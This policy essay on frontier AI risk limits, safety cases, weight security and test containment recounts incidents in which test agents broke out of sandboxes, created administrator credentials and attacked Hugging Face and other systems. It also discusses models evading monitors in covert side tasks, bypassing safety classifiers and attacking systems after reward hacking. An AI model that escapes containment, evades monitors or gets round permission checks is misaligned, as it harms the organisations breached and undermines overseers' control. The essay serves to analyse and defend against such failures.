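Much of the delay came from developers failing to notice the incidents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic began notifying organisations within days of finding its three incidents. In the Medicare case, however, OpenAI held the information for at least 29 of the 83 days. A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have helped in that case, but it would have done little for the organisations in Anthropic's case, who needed someone to be watching the tests in April.

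### Why the cases do not give a rate

These reports can't be used to estimate the probability that an agent will break out, because the number of relevant runs is unknown. OpenAI says its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but nobody outside the company knows how many of those agents had any route to the internet, or how many break-ins the review missed.

Two other counts show how much the choice of runs matters. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. In UK AISI's July tests, Scientific American reports, agents took actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in twelve. The second rate is almost 2,000 times the first. AISI's agents all had internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs may have had none, and the two reviews counted different kinds of behaviour. AISI's figure also depends heavily on one model,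 Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 actions. UK AISI cautioned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

The list of known cases is also probably incomplete. Hugging Face is the only breached organisation known to have detected the intrusion on its own. People found most of the other cases by going back through old records.

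In these cases, containment failed during testing, a stage that release decisions do not cover. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so no release review would have examined it. OpenAI's rules for Critical models did not apply either, because the company had not yet classed any model as Critical. A company could follow its framework closely and still have an accident like this one, so containment during testing needs its own requirements.

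### OpenAI's account and its critics'

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It stresses that the models lacked the safeguards of its public products, that no human directed the attack, and that other developers' models will soon have similar abilities. These points are all relevant. A test with the safeguards off is poor evidence of how an agent will behave for an ordinary customer. OpenAI also published far more detail about its failure than it had to.

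OpenAI's critics in Congress put more of the blame on the company. Representative Greg Casar called its answers to his questions "insufficient", complained that it had not released its logs, and pointed to "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that the agents' campaign to evade safeguards had been "more sprawling and significant" than OpenAI had disclosed.

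Blumenthal had good grounds for saying so. Days earlier, outside researchers had reported roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers thought OpenAI staff had probably learned of the activity at the time and shut the agents down.

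Fortune also criticises the terms of the outside investigation. OpenAI set its scope, which covered little more than the attack on Hugging Face and excluded the later breach of OpenAI's own network. METR confirms those limits but says that OpenAI twice invited its team back, for six days on site in total, and supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the team complained of gaps. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it cannot establish what OpenAI knew in May and June.

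The two sides also differ over whether the main problem was the network or the models. A better network would have stopped Anthropic's incidents, and perhaps OpenAI's. But OpenAI's own analysis found that probing of hidden files and system limits had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded it. A better network would contain that behaviour but not remove it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests treating three of the year's disclosures as separate kinds of failure with separate remedies, rather than as steps in a worsening trend. That is sensible for deciding what to fix. For judging the overall danger, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), puts more weight on the fact that in three of the summer's incidents a model acted against real systems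 in ways that nobody had specifically authorised.

The limited harm is only partly reassuring, because the agents were trying to get test answers and statistics and had little reason to destroy anything or demand money. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to build groups of agents like these deliberately, and they would choose more harmful goals.

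## Setting a risk limit and arguing that a model stays below it

Nobody can say whether OpenAI took an acceptable risk with the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because neither OpenAI nor any government had said how much risk was acceptable. Most proposals for a stronger standard start with a stated limit on risk and ask each developer to show that its models stay below it.

### From a limit to a rule

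*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. It comes from SaferAI, which later scored the company frameworks.

The first step is to set a risk tolerance, for example a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. For harms that are hard to price, Campos and colleagues suggest describing a scenario and limiting its probability, for example to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A developer can treat the tolerance as a budget. If it wants its model to be very good at programming, and therefore more useful to hackers, it has to accept less risk elsewhere.

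The next step is to build a risk model, which breaks the path from the AI model to the harm into stages and estimates a probability for each. For an attack on a company's network, the stages might be finding a flaw, writing malware that exploits it and getting the malware in unnoticed. Test scores are of little use until someone connects them to these stages. Campos and colleagues propose asking a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to be able to do to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large US company by ten percentage points. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, a test made of those tasks would help estimate the risk of crime. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it asked 14 experts to help set pass marks for Astra's biology tests.

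The developer then needs two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator tracks danger, usually by measuring a model's ability, but it can also measure something outside the company, such as criminals' growing use of language models. A key control indicator tracks the strength of the safeguards, for example how many jailbreaks succeed each month or how hard the model weights are to steal. The number of blocked requests would be a poor measure of safety, because it can fall when filters stop blocking harmless requests, even if the safeguards are just as strong. Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

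An if-then rule links the two indicators. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks called Cybench, the developer must protect the model's weights to level 3 of a published security scale. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Any two of the risk limit, the level of danger and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. If the safeguards cannot reach the required strength, the developer must pause development until they can. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so Campos and colleagues expect developers would mostly have to control risk by limiting what their models can do.

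Company frameworks already contain if-then commitments but, as SaferAI's review found, they leave out the limit.

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, using past trends to predict which thresholds the new model will cross. Security takes a long time to build, and a developer with a finished model faces commercial pressure to release it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

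### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that criminals make 200 serious attempts a year to use a model for an attack that would do $500 million in damage. When the safeguards fail to stop an attempt, the model's help gives it a 1% chance of success. The safeguards fail 5% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks each year is

200 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1

or one every ten years. If the limit is one attack a century, or 0.01 a year, this model exceeds it tenfold.

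The same formula shows how strong the safeguards must be. Let *N* be the number of attempts, *s* the chance of success once past the safeguards, *f* the chance that the safeguards fail and *L* the limit. Then *N* × *s* × *f* must be no more than *L*, so

*f* ≤ *L* / (*N* × *s*) = 0.01 / (200 × 0.01) = 0.005

The safeguards may fail at most 0.5% of the time, so they must stop 99.5% of attempts instead of 95%.

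That answer depends heavily on the 1% chance of success, which would be very hard to estimate. Changing it tenfold in either direction gives these results:

| Chance of success once past the safeguards | Expected attacks a year without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 95% |
| 1% | 2 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 20 | 99.95% |

If safeguards stop 95% of attempts, the risk just meets the limit in the top row and is a hundred times the limit in the bottom row. Changing the number of attempts tenfold would have the same effect. Stronger requirements are also harder to verify. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need about 600 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 0.5%, and about 6,000 to show one below 0.05%. Real attackers would also have to resemble the testers.

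The calculation also leaves out failures that affect many attempts at once. Suppose the safeguards normally stop 99.5% of attempts, but there is a 2% chance each year that someone publishes a universal jailbreak that defeats them for the whole year. Without safeguards the model would lead to two attacks a year, so this possibility adds 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 expected attacks a year, which is four times the limit even if the safeguards meet their target the rest of the time.

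### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The most quoted risk limit comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks that each type of failure that would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred such types of failure, which gives a total of about one failure in ten million hours. A fleet of 10,000 airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would fly 30 million hours, so the limit would still allow about three catastrophic accidents a year. An AI risk limit set per conversation could sound just as strict yet allow frequent disasters across billions of conversations.

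The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started from the risk to the public. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, it said that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. Those accidents killed roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal comes to about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of one core-damage event per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With nearly a hundred US reactors, that is about a 1% chance each year of core damage somewhere in the country. The worked example has a similar limit, but core damage doesn't always harm the public. Half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

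AI has no accident record like the ones behind these numbers, and a new model may differ from the last one in unexpected ways. The nuclear commission also acknowledged large uncertainties in the estimates underlying its goals. It used the goals to judge whether its rules as a whole were strict enough, and did not require each plant to prove it had met them. A government could use an AI risk limit in the same way before anyone knows how to measure compliance exactly.

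### Safety cases and what defeats them

A developer with a risk limit still has to argue that its model stays below it. Engineers make this argument in a safety case, which divides the main claim into smaller ones. Because a safety case covers only a stated setting, a good argument that a model is safe as a chatbot does little to show that the same model is safe as an agent with internet access. Few complete safety cases exist for frontier AI so far. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), in which safety-assurance researchers apply methods from older industries to AI, bases its case study on theoretical "sketches".

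The main forms of argument correspond to the factors in the worked example. A developer can argue that the model could not make an attempt succeed (an inability argument) or that the safeguards would stop the attempt (a control argument). When the danger comes from the model itself, the developer can also argue that the model would not make the attempt (a trustworthiness argument).

An argument from inability is the simplest to test, but it stops holding as models improve. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic partly relied on Claude Opus 4.6's limited ability to carry out long software tasks. By November, its new model had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An inability argument also fails if the tests do not bring out everything the model can do,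 or if the developer has misjudged which abilities are necessary for harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an argument that a scheming model could do no harm without stealth and an awareness of its situation. The argument had not established that every route to harm requires both. This was a serious gap, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed little stealth. The full safety case closed it by examining each route and adding controls.

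Control arguments usually depend on a red team. If it cannot defeat the safeguards, the developer infers that the model or its users would fail too. This inference fails when the real attacker is better than the red team. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that it becomes hard to justify once a model's abilities rival those of human experts. A more ordinary failure is a safeguard that is not running, as happened with Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on its contractors' conversations. After disclosing that gap, the company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its February rating of "very low but not negligible" had depended partly on those filters.

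*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* expects developers to need trustworthiness arguments for sufficiently advanced systems, because these arguments remain valid as models improve. They are also the hardest to support, because a developer has to infer what a model will do in situations nobody has tested, and the model may know when it is being tested. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found no method that gave strong assurance of this kind for language models. Some researchers therefore assume in their safety cases that the model is misaligned and rely only on inability and control arguments. That is prudent for now, but both arguments weaken as models become more capable.

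### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's assessments of its own misalignment risk are the most developed public example of such an argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave almost the same rating in February 2026, raised it to "low" in August, and kept it there for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

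The August risk report contains the full argument, and the system cards for later models update it. Anthropic makes eight main claims, five of which cover three kinds of misalignment:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Faults Anthropic knows about | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown severe faults throughout the model's behaviour | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
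| Unknown severe faults in particular contexts | Low expected harm | Likely |

The other claims are that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could occur, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The table resembles the multiplication in the worked example but uses words instead of numbers.

The claim about covert capabilities supports much of the rest of the argument. A model with such capabilities could get around Anthropic's oversight without anyone noticing. The lack of any sign of severe misalignment is therefore good evidence that there is little to find if Anthropic's models don't have these capabilities, but weak evidence otherwise.

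Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the previous version, includes results that make this claim somewhat harder to defend. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a covert side task without a monitor catching it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time when it could not reason at length first, and 13.9% of the time when it could. Claude Mythos Preview, the company's stealthiest model until then, had reached 15% against an older and weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been at its own release. This conclusion is reasonable, but it means that Anthropic has to keep improving its monitors just to keep its oversight equally effective.

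A 22% success rate is less worrying if a model would have to avoid detection many times. If a plan required five separate hidden actions, each with an independent 22% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan would go unnoticed about once in 2,000 tries. Anthropic made a similar argument in August, saying that a misaligned model would probably act more than once and that people would probably catch one of the attempts in time to limit the harm. The argument works best for slow damage, such as a gradual weakening of safety research. It is weaker for a single irreversible act, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. The attempts would also not be independent if the model had found a blind spot in the monitor that it could use every time.

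Anthropic's claim about known faults has a similar weakness. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. According to the card, the model did so to finish the user's task and not for any goal of its own. But a model can do serious harm without a goal of its own, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. When Anthropic published its August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of UK AISI's July incident with Mythos 5.

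The good test results for Mythos 5.2 are hard to weigh because, as cheema pointed out, Anthropic did not estimate how the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. The argument's age is also a problem, because the August report covers events only up to 15 July, almost four months before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even the month between 15 July and the report's publication now seems like quite a while.

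The rating also does not follow from the argument. Anthropic raised it to "low" in August because it was uncertain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. This was cautious, and more honest than pretending nothing had changed, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence would raise the rating again. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such assessments "a function of vibes", though he tentatively agrees that the risk is still low and says most of the resulting decisions are good.

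Outside review has helped only a little. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report, and they could check the reasoning but not the evidence behind it.

Anthropic's rating of the risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low" may well be right, and it has explained its reasons clearly enough for critics to challenge them one at a time, which is more than most developers have done. But the rating cannot show that the model is below a limit, because "low" could mean one chance in a hundred a year or one in a million. Anthropic's February report did use a number for severity, giving priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, but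 it gave no figure for the probability of that sabotage.

### Whether the numbers are worth having

Many people object that such probabilities are guesses, and that writing them as numbers makes them look like measurements. In the worked example, if each of the three estimates is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of 10^√3, or about 54. The estimate is one attack every ten years, but the true rate could then be one every 540 years or five a year. The limit of one a century is well inside that range, so the calculation cannot establish whether the model stays below the limit. Campos and colleagues concede that linking abilities to probabilities of harm is difficult with current methods.

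They reply that developers set a limit whether or not they write it down. A company that releases the model in the example with safeguards that stop 95% of attempts has accepted the resulting risk. Refusing to estimate that risk only makes the company's choice harder for others to see.

This reply is right about the choice, but it does not improve the estimates. A company might accept a risk without knowing how large it is, and a made-up number would not help. A number can do harm if a developer picks its inputs after learning what answer it needs. With 200 attempts a year, cutting the estimated chance of success from 1% to 0.1% would bring the estimated risk from ten times the limit to within it, and few outsiders could prove the lower figure wrong.

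The arithmetic is still useful for reasoning about a decision, though not as a measurement. Two people who disagree about a release can use it to find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the model's abilities or the strength of the filters. It can also show that a safeguard is inadequate under almost any plausible assumptions, or that testing one input further would be wasted effort because another matters far more. A developer should publish a range for each input and explain what it would do if the worst values were true. In the example, if there were ten times as many attempts and each had ten times the chance of success, the safeguards would have to stop 99.995% of attempts. No developer could show today that its safeguards do this, so one that released the model anyway would have to defend its more hopeful assumptions in public.

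### Who should set the limit

Companies currently set their own risk limits. They know the most about their models, but they also earn money from releasing them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that developing and releasing its AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because doing so kept the company in a position to do useful things. This may be true, but a company is poorly placed to judge how much risk other people should bear so that it can survive.

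A single company also cannot decide how to divide a risk limit that applies to the whole industry. If society will accept one attack a century and ten developers each allow themselves one a century, the total is one a decade. Anthropic's February report set out to assess both the risk its own systems add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, which is a good start. But somebody still has to divide the limit among developers, and each developer has a reason to ask for a larger share.

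Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft. Until that happens, they want developers to state their own limits, consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. An expert regulator could do well at deciding which test score corresponds to which level of danger, and at changing the score when a new model or jailbreak makes it obsolete. A legislature would be too slow for that. But technical expertise cannot settle how many deaths to accept in exchange for faster medical research, and the people who lose out from that decision should be able to vote out whoever made it.

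It makes most sense for a legislature to set the overall risk limit, or at least the principle behind it, and for an expert regulator to turn that into thresholds and divide the permitted risk among developers. The companies would then have to supply the evidence that their models stay within the limits. They could still argue that a limit was too strict, but they would have to persuade the regulator or the legislature.

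## Security of models, test environments and open releases

Any estimate of residual risk assumes the safeguards are running and the developer still controls the model. That assumption fails if a thief copies the weights, if an agent gets out of its test environment, or if the developer publishes the weights itself. A stronger standard would therefore need engineering requirements as well as a risk limit. Some of these requirements are easy to meet, such as checking that a test network is offline, but others, such as protection against the best state hackers, may take years.

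### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model can run it without paying to train it. The US policy research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, draws on interviews with about 30 experts and defines five security levels (SLs) by the attacker that each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

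| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person, interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
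| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data shows how SL4 differs from ordinary corporate security. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, whereas its answers are short. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the hardware let out only one megabit a second, copying would take about 185 days, giving the security team time to notice. The slower connection could still carry some 20,000 words a second, enough for perhaps a thousand people to receive answers at once. A popular service needs far more, and RAND's experts argued heatedly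 over whether such limits can work without harming legitimate use.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore a rough guide, and a company that meets every item on the SL4 list may still not be safe from the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop.

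Companies do not publish the security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts leading developers at roughly SL3, with some measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run on some systems and limits outgoing data, although it enforces that limit in the network rather than in hardware. Even SL3 may be too high an estimate. SL3 is supposed to deal with misused insider access, but according to reports the essay cites, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Being able to use a model is much less serious than holding its weights.

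*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay from August 2025, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. The companies' case for safety therefore depends partly on extremists being unable to steal the weights, and SL3 is a reasonable minimum for that threat. A model that would be dangerous in the hands of a hostile government needs stronger security, and Google DeepMind's framework has recommended levels up to about SL4 for its most advanced thresholds.

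Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most recent detailed account of what stronger security requires. In April 2026 the company began a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. A rich company can therefore make large improvements in a few months if it accepts product delays.

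It is less certain that companies can reach the higher levels. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", that some of the work might take years, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed a preliminary study from May to September so that staff could work on general hardening. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on 19 October, reports a working prototype of the company's main workflows under extreme security, and Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype is encouraging, but it mainly tested how much such security would reduce productivity and did not focus on physical security, so it falls well short of showing that SL5 is achievable.

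The timetable is more worrying, because Anthropic's most valuable model could arrive months before the defences meant to protect it. Anthropic thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for hardening its internal systems is 1 July 2027. It still expects to have met most of its goals by the time such models exist.

A thief might also take the techniques for building a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's method to these techniques, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It cites evidence that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen technique could save a rival years of work. Developers can probably start on the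 first three levels of protection now. The top two might involve government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel, which would make it harder for developers to recruit scientists and for scientists to work together.

Critics can fairly question whether very strict security is worth its cost. If anyone can download a similar model six months later, preventing a theft only delays access by six months. That may be plenty of time to patch software before criminals get a new hacking tool, but it is a weak reason to rebuild a data centre for a model with no unusual dangers. A sensible rule would require SL3 of every frontier developer now, and a dated plan for SL4 from those whose models cross the highest capability thresholds. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the riskiest internal models, where a developer can try stricter controls before extending them to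 the whole company.

### Assessing a model before staff use it

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains why this period of internal use can be more dangerous than a release. The model is usually the company's most capable, and it may have access to training systems, security controls and the code for its own successors. Some staff use versions trained without refusals, and few outsiders can check any of this.

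Access short of a public release can extend well beyond a handful of researchers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters failed to cover its contractors' conversations, which gave roughly 50,000 people access without those filters.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would cover harm the model causes on its own initiative and harm caused by an employee who misuses or steals it. Developers would answer the same three questions about each.

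| Question | Evidence about the model | Evidence about employees |
|---|---|---|
| Means: could it, or they, do serious harm? | Tests of hacking, research ability and hidden reasoning | How much more harm a person could do with this model than with public ones |
| Motive: would it, or they, try? | Planted opportunities to misbehave, records of past misbehaviour | Vetting, records of security violations |
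| Opportunity: could it, or they, get away with it? | Permissions, monitoring, attempts by testers to defeat the controls | Number of people with each kind of access, logs |

These questions correspond to the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments in a safety case. Delaney and colleagues likewise expect motive to matter most in the long run.

They would require a developer to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public, not that the risk is zero. That makes the assessment practical, but the standard is weak if the public systems are themselves dangerous. A regulator with an overall risk limit would need to know the total risk as well as the added risk.

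The proposed deadline could also come too late to prevent harm. When a new model undermines an earlier safety case, the developer would have 14 days to submit an update. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A regulator could still use the update, but a stronger standard would also require a short check before the model gets any important permissions.

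Leading companies have made only partial commitments to such a check:

- **OpenAI** requires security controls during development for models at its High level, but ties its other safeguards to release until a model reaches Critical, according to the policy text that METR quotes. It made Astra pass alignment evaluations before wide internal use. The Future of Life Institute had urged it to assess internal risks before such use and not afterwards.
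- **Anthropic** put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before internal use. For its fuller alignment audit, however, the company wrote that the officer in charge "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before the audit is complete. That rule appears in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive, because the company retired the goal containing it in October 2026 and has not yet replaced it.
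- **Google DeepMind** has extended its framework to cover internal use, the Future of Life Institute reports, but it remains unclear who could halt deployment independently of the company's executives.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also warns that some internal models may never be evaluated. Researchers make variants for single experiments, including models deliberately trained to deceive or cheat. The essay recommends a complete inventory and an automatic process to pick out the variants that need a full assessment.

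Most of this is possible now. Delaney and colleagues would let developers reuse recent test results and write short reports when little has changed, so most of the work should come with large jumps in ability. A one-day check is a small delay for a model that took months to train. A full audit takes longer, and a company racing a rival will be reluctant to leave its best coding model unused. A reasonable compromise is to let staff use the model during the audit without giving it access to weights, training systems or the internet, and to add permissions as the evidence comes in.

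### Containing tests

A hacking test has to show what a model can do with its safeguards off, so the developer cannot remove every danger but can make sure that a mistake stays inside the test environment. The failures of 2026 suggest five requirements for doing this.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default, checked before each test | Irregular's test networks were online when Anthropic told its models they were not |
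| Few credentials, kept outside the test and replaced after an intrusion | An OpenAI model found key material left by earlier agents and made itself an administrator credential |
| A solvable task with explicit limits | OpenAI's agents worked on tasks that none of its models had ever solved |
| Logs, and live monitoring that can stop a test | Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for months |
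| A rehearsed shutdown, with one person responsible | OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a test and let it continue |

Axios reports that a model used key material left behind by agents in a separate test run. Stopping one group of agents would not have been enough, which shows why cleaning up test environments matters as much as isolating them.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations to follow the first four requirements when they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and says it follows them itself. Before a test begins, evaluators should also have the model look for weaknesses in its own enclosure, under close supervision and without internet access. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", not as claims about the environment. A false claim can give the model a reason to doubt that anything it encounters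 is real, as may have happened in Irregular's tests. Before its incident, OpenAI disabled internet access only for some tasks, and it has since tightened its restrictions.

Anthropic's live monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This would have been valuable in April, but people still have to act sensibly on alerts. If such a monitor had wrongly stopped 1% of the 141,006 cyber runs that Anthropic later reviewed, it would have raised about 1,400 false alarms to catch six real cases. Restarting a test is easy, so the false alarms could be worth accepting, but staff who see hundreds of them may start to dismiss real ones. Something similar has happened in Anthropic's training, where human reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed environments as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

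A rehearsed shutdown would go beyond Anthropic's list, which relies on the monitor to end an individual run. OpenAI's staff had the technical means to stop ExploitGym in June, but no rule that made stopping the default when nobody understood what was happening. A developer could rehearse a shutdown like a fire drill, by announcing a simulated escape and measuring how long staff take to halt every agent and cancel its credentials.

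The main drawback of containment is delay. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for part of August 2026, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Some training environments were still waiting for manual review at the end of the month. OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable training runs adds about 20% to the computing used for those runs. The delays and extra computing are noticeable for companies that release models every few months, but they are manageable, and both companies have continued to release leading models.

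Containment during training needs more research. If a monitor penalises a model for trying to escape, the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than to stop trying. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid this incentive, but it has not shown how well the change works. It is also hard to contain agents that need the internet for ordinary work, such as the one that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Before tests that give unreleased models internet access, Anthropic wants to establish whether evaluators can reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeds its limits. Other agents with similar access need the same check.

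### Publishing model weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up every control described so far except those built into the model. It cannot withdraw the copies, and RAND notes that securing any particular copy then has no value. A leak has the same effect. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A developer should want stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model through its own servers, because people can keep using a flawed open version for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody discovers a flaw that adds 1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe for as long as the flawed version is in use. A company that hosts its own model and fixes the flaw within a month has added less than 0.1%. If the model is open and people use the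 flawed version for five years, the flaw adds about 5%, roughly sixty times as much.

Openness also has large benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Outside researchers can examine and alter the model's internal activity, which they cannot do through an ordinary chat service, and may find faults that the developer missed. Small companies and poorer countries can adapt a model they could not afford to train. Open models also reduce the power of a few companies and governments over a technology that many people depend on. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release, citing national security. People worried about misuse see this case as a reason to keep the ability to switch a model off, while supporters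 of open models see it as evidence of how quickly users can lose a model that somebody else controls.

The case for restricting a release therefore depends on what the model can do, and most open models are too weak to need special treatment. A regulator could ask for four kinds of evidence when a model is near a dangerous capability threshold.

The developer could first test a version that it has deliberately trained to be as dangerous as possible. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, developers already make such models to estimate the highest ability that someone could bring out after release. An ordinary refusal test is weak evidence that an open model is safe, because users can change the model. If even the altered version falls well below the threshold, the developer has a good inability argument that does not depend on safeguards. The altered version needs strict security, because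 malicious users would want it.

Comparing a new model with those people can already download would show how much risk its release adds. If a published model can help just as much with an attack, withholding the new one achieves little. But each developer can make this argument about the last release, and many small increases can take the whole field past a limit that no single release appeared to break. The regulator should therefore also compare each model with a fixed limit.

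Independent testers could then check whether the safeguards survive further training. Present methods offer little assurance that they do. Users can remove filters and refusals, and UK AISI's work on protein models suggests that even filtering the training data may not protect a model that users train further. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that later training can also change a model's behaviour well outside the subject of that training. The company trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then attacked outside systems and gave advice on making biological weapons when doing so would satisfy a grader. Anthropic was studying its own training, not open models, and deliberately chose bad environments. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a model will keep its original behaviour after strangers retrain it.

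Finally, the developer could offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. Real use would reveal some dangers while the developer could still respond, and defenders could use the model to find and repair weaknesses first. Researchers and small companies would lose some of the benefit during the delay, and a competitor might publish a similar model in the meantime. The delay would also do little against dangers that appear only after someone retrains the model.

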